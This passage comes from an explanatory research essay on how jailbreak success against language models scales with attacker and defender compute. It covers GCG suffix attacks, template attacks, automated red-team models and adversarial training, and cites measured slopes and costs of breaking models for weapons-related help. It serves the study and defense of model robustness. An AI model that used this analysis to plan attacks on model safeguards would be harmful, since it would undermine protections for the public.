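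Uncertainty in the slopes can cause the same problem when a defender compares two training recipes. Suppose one has an attack success rate of 10% at the largest measured budget and an exponent of −0.2, while the other has 12% and −0.3. The second recipe should overtake the first at about six times that budget. But with five budgets spanning a factor of 100 and 10% scatter, the difference of 0.1 between the exponents has an uncertainty of about ±0.12, so the second recipe might never catch up.

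The reply is more convincing when the decision is about the next run. In the running example, the rate is about 10% at a budget of 100, and both the power law and the curve with a floor predict a worthwhile reduction at 1,000. A defender who thinks a fall to 7% justifies the larger run doesn't need to know which is right. If the target is 1%, the defender does need to know, because the power law reaches it at a finite budget and the curve with a floor never does.

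A defender can avoid relying on the distant forecast by increasing the budget tenfold at a time and refitting after each run. Each new run is a held-out test of the previous fit. Even if every run has to start from scratch, runs at 100 and 1,000 add only 11% to the compute of a run at 10,000, and they can show early on if the curve has flattened.

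## When the attacker's compute grows too

Even an accurate forecast of robustness to a fixed attack can be wrong about whether a model becomes safer, because attackers get more compute too. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with attack compute against both undefended and adversarially trained models. Whether a defender makes progress therefore depends on how fast each side's compute changes the success rate.

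### One law for both sides

In the log-odds form, attack compute raises the odds of success as a power law and defense compute lowers them as another. The simplest way to combine the two is

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = K\,A^{a}\,D^{-d},$$

where $y$ is the attack success rate, $A$ is now attack compute per input, $D$ is total defense compute, and $K$ is a constant. A fixed attack keeps $A$ constant, so a researcher who plots the odds against $D$ sees only the exponent $-d$.

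To find what an attacker needs in order to keep up, hold the odds at some value $o$ and solve for $A$:

$$A = \left(\frac{o}{K}\right)^{1/a} D^{\,d/a}.$$

On log-log axes this is a straight line with slope $d/a$, the iso-success slope. If the slope is 0.5 and the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs only 41% more compute to keep the same success rate. If both sides multiply their compute by $m$, the odds of a successful attack change by a factor of $m^{a-d}$. The defender therefore gains when both sides double their compute only if $d > a$, so that the iso-success slope is above 1.

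Suppose $a = 1$, $d = 0.5$ and the attack success rate is 2%, so the odds are about 0.0204. Doubling defense compute alone ten times divides the odds by $2^5 = 32$ and lowers the rate to about 0.06%. Doubling both attack and defense compute ten times multiplies the odds by $2^{10}/2^5 = 32$ and raises the rate to about 40%.

| $d$ (with $a = 1$) | Iso-success slope | Rate after ten doublings of defense alone | Rate after ten doublings of both |
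|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.00006% | 0.06% |

The exponent against a fixed attack is negative in every row, but only in the last row does the model become safer when both sides' compute grows. The attacker's exponent matters just as much. With $a = 0.4$, the same $d$ of 0.5 gives an iso-success slope of 1.25, and doubling both sides' compute ten times lowers the attack success rate from 2% to 1%.

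Attack compute and defense compute can grow at different rates. If attack compute grows as $D^{g}$, the odds follow $D^{ag-d}$, so a defender who always tests with the strongest attack they can run measures the exponent $ag-d$ instead of $-d$. In the first row of the table, that exponent is zero when attack compute grows only as the square root of defense compute.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, also model expected success in military and cyber conflict as a function of both sides' investments. One of their measures of the attacker's advantage is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a given level of success. Under the joint law, this ratio is proportional to $D^{1-d/a}$, so the attacker's advantage grows with $D$ at every budget if the iso-success slope $d/a$ is below 1.

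In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investments by both sides favor the attacker at first and the defender later. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. Once the defender's investment covers nearly everything, the attacker has few gaps left to exploit. The joint law has constant exponents and can't represent such a reversal, so a slope below 1 at the budgets tested doesn't rule one out. Nobody has shown that adversarial training comes close to full coverage, and the weak transfer from suffix attacks to prefix attacks suggests that large gaps remain.

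### The measured slopes

Howe and colleagues measured the iso-success slope directly. For each checkpoint, they recorded GCG's success rate after every iteration, interpolated to find where it crossed 2%, and converted that iteration count into FLOPs per input. They then plotted this attack compute against the checkpoint's defense compute. For Pythia models on the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every size, so an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. The slopes were worse for the defender when adversarial training had not included the attack or threat model.

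In an October 2024 talk based on earlier data, Gleave, one of the researchers, said that doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs, which is a slope of 1. The final paper puts the slope "below 1", which is less favorable to the defender and covers a wide range. Over ten doublings of defense compute, a slope of 0.8 multiplies the attacker's requirement by 256, while a slope of 0.5 multiplies it by only 32.

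The measurements are also noisy. With 500 inputs, a 2% success rate has a counting error of about 31%. Converting a rate into attack compute divides its error on the log scale by $a$, so the error roughly doubles if $a$ is 0.5. When GCG doesn't reach 2% within its allowed iterations, the interpolation gives no value. Leaving out these checkpoints removes some of the most robust results, which can make the slope look lower than it is.

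Repeating the measurement at other success rates would be one way to check the joint law. Under this law, the target $o$ changes only the height of the iso-success line, so the lines for 2% and 20% should be parallel. If they are not, the attacker's exponent changes as the defender trains, and a single slope is too simple a description.

### A second extrapolation, across model sizes

As models grow, their curves on the plot move up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome a given amount of defense compute. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope for any one model. If it continues, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

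Part of any such movement is automatic, because a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much compute for each attack iteration and each training example. If the numbers of iterations and examples stayed the same, the model's curve would shift diagonally, parallel to the line of slope 1, and neither side would gain. The defender gains only if the larger model also takes more iterations to break or less training to defend. Larger Pythia models need fewer training rounds.

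Canale's estimate for the spam task allows a rough calculation of the gain. The defense compute needed to hold a fixed 128-iteration attack to a 10% success rate grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, while the attack's own compute grows in proportion to $N$. The joint law matches both facts only if $K$ is proportional to $N^{0.60d-a}$, which is $N^{-0.7}$ for the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $d = 0.5$. With the same starting success rate of 2%, the law then gives three different results.

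| Change in the model | Change in each side's compute | New attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 6.1% |
| 10 times larger | 10 times | 1.3% |
| 10 times larger | 100 times | 3.9% |

The second row, which supports the optimistic forecast, assumes that both sides' compute grows in proportion to model size, as pretraining compute does in the Pythia family. The third row is closer to current practice if each side spends a fixed share of pretraining compute. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recommendation increase training data along with model size, so their pretraining compute grows as $N^2$. With these exponents, the defender stops gaining once compute on both sides grows faster than $N^{1.4}$. Whether the defense wins therefore depends on how much compute each side adds as models grow, as well as on model size.

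The exponent of 0.60 may not hold at larger sizes either. If it rose to 1, the advantage in the second row would disappear. The spam data show only weak signs of such a rise, but Canale found clearer signs when training Qwen2.5 models to stop giving risky answers to questions about topics such as power-seeking. There the exponent for required compute was 0.48 across all models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but 0.71 across those with at least 3 billion. A curved fit put it at 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. These checks were exploratory and concern a different kind of training, so they are a reason to treat the spam estimate with caution but not to correct it.

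The forecast of a defender's advantage also rests on only two model families and a handful of classification tasks. Gleave saw little overall change in the balance between attackers and defenders with scale, partly because larger models are more valuable to exploit. That added value can justify a larger attack budget, so an attacker may match or exceed the growth in the compute an attack requires.

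Canale warns that a fixed attacker may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures, which makes the burden of defending large models look too small. The remedy is to estimate the exponent with both a fixed attacker and one that grows with the target model. The difference between the estimates shows how much of the apparent trend comes from the attacker's limits. GCG with 128 iterations is only partly a growing attacker, because it uses more FLOPs on a larger model but keeps the same number of iterations and candidate suffixes.

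### Paying once or paying per input

The iso-success plot compares defense compute, the total that the developer uses once for each model, with attack compute, the amount that the attacker must use again for each new input.

In the published training schedule, each round attacks 200 inputs. If every attack runs to its full length, the smallest Pythia model's 60 rounds contain about 438,000 GCG iterations. A 128-iteration attack on one email therefore takes about 1/3,400 of the defense compute. For the models that train for five rounds, the share is about 1/325. This agrees with Gleave's remark that defense takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack, but the comparison is between protecting a model against everyone and attacking it once.

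With the first of those ratios, attackers who run the full attack on more than 3,400 emails between them use more compute than the defender. Suppose the defender now doubles its compute and the iso-success slope is 0.5. The added defense takes as much compute as 3,400 of the original attacks, and each attack needs 41% more compute to succeed as often. Once attackers try more than about 8,200 emails, their added compute exceeds the defender's, even though the slope is well below 1.

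If 2% of attacks succeed, an attacker who needs only one success must attack 50 inputs on average, so the expected compute is about 50 times the compute per input. That may still be a tiny fraction of the defense compute. Whether the attack is practical depends on the height of the iso-success curve, which the slope does not measure. If attacking one input takes $10^{22}$ FLOPs, few people have enough compute to do it, even if the slope is 0.3. At $10^{12}$ FLOPs it is trivial, and a slope of 2 would not change that until defense compute had grown a great deal.

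*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organization that took part in the study by Howe and colleagues, estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempted attacks. Such a price is more useful than an iso-success slope to someone deciding whether to release a model, but a single price doesn't show how it would change with more adversarial training.

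The division between one-time and per-input compute is not always clean, because an attacker can also use a large amount of compute once and reuse the result. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with roughly as much compute as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, and could then run it against many targets. The joint law has no term for this initial compute, which may improve every later attack without adding to the compute used per input.

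*GPT-Red* also reports a smaller controlled run in which attacker and defender trained against each other. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then rose when the attacker found another. A straight line fitted to one of these declines would have predicted lasting progress just before the next rise. Robustness on separate tests nevertheless improved fairly steadily. GPT-5.6 later kept GPT-Red's success rate below 4% in a held-out exercise, though the paper still calls robustness "far from solved."

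Defenders can also use more compute on each input, for example by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that this extra compute adds robustness mainly to models that training has already made somewhat robust.

### Comparing models by the compute it takes to break them

Classical computer security rates a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* applies this idea to language models. It plots the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average compute the attacker has used, then finds the compute at which half of them succeed.

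They tested Qwen2.5 chat models with GCG and with an attack that picks from ready-made prompt templates. The compute below is in units of $10^{12}$ FLOPs.

| Attack | Compute to 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute to 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success rate after ten attempts, small and large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
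| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

The template results best show why compute is worth measuring. The success rates were nearly the same, at 99% and 94%, but the larger model took almost three times as much compute to break. With GCG, the success rate also fell noticeably, so an ordinary evaluation of success rate would have detected some of the improvement.

The 20-fold increase in the attacker's compute is weaker evidence of better defenses than it seems. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and GCG's compute per step is nearly proportional to model size, so most of the increase would have occurred even if both models had been broken after the same number of steps. Model size leaves only a factor of about 1.3 unexplained. The attacker still needs 20 times as much compute, but the developer also needs more compute to train and run the larger model.

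An attacker who can choose between attacks will also avoid much of that increase. Against the larger model, templates took about one eighteenth of the compute that GCG did, so for an attacker with access to both, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose only 2.8-fold. As defense compute grows, the attack whose iso-success line has the smallest slope eventually determines how much compute the attacker needs.

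That smallest slope may even be negative. The researchers compared a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to a version given extra reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The extra training raised the compute an attacker needs for 50% success by about 16% with templates, and by 43% with an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. But it made the model easier to break with GCG, which stayed below 50% success for all ten steps against the original model but not against the retrained one. The researchers attribute this to the difference between natural language and the token sequences that GCG finds.

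The tests stopped at ten attempts and included no attacks adapted to a particular defense, so breaking the models may take less compute than measured. To estimate the iso-success slope for chat models, researchers would have to repeat these measurements on successive checkpoints of one adversarial-training run, using several attacks and enough compute to break the later checkpoints.
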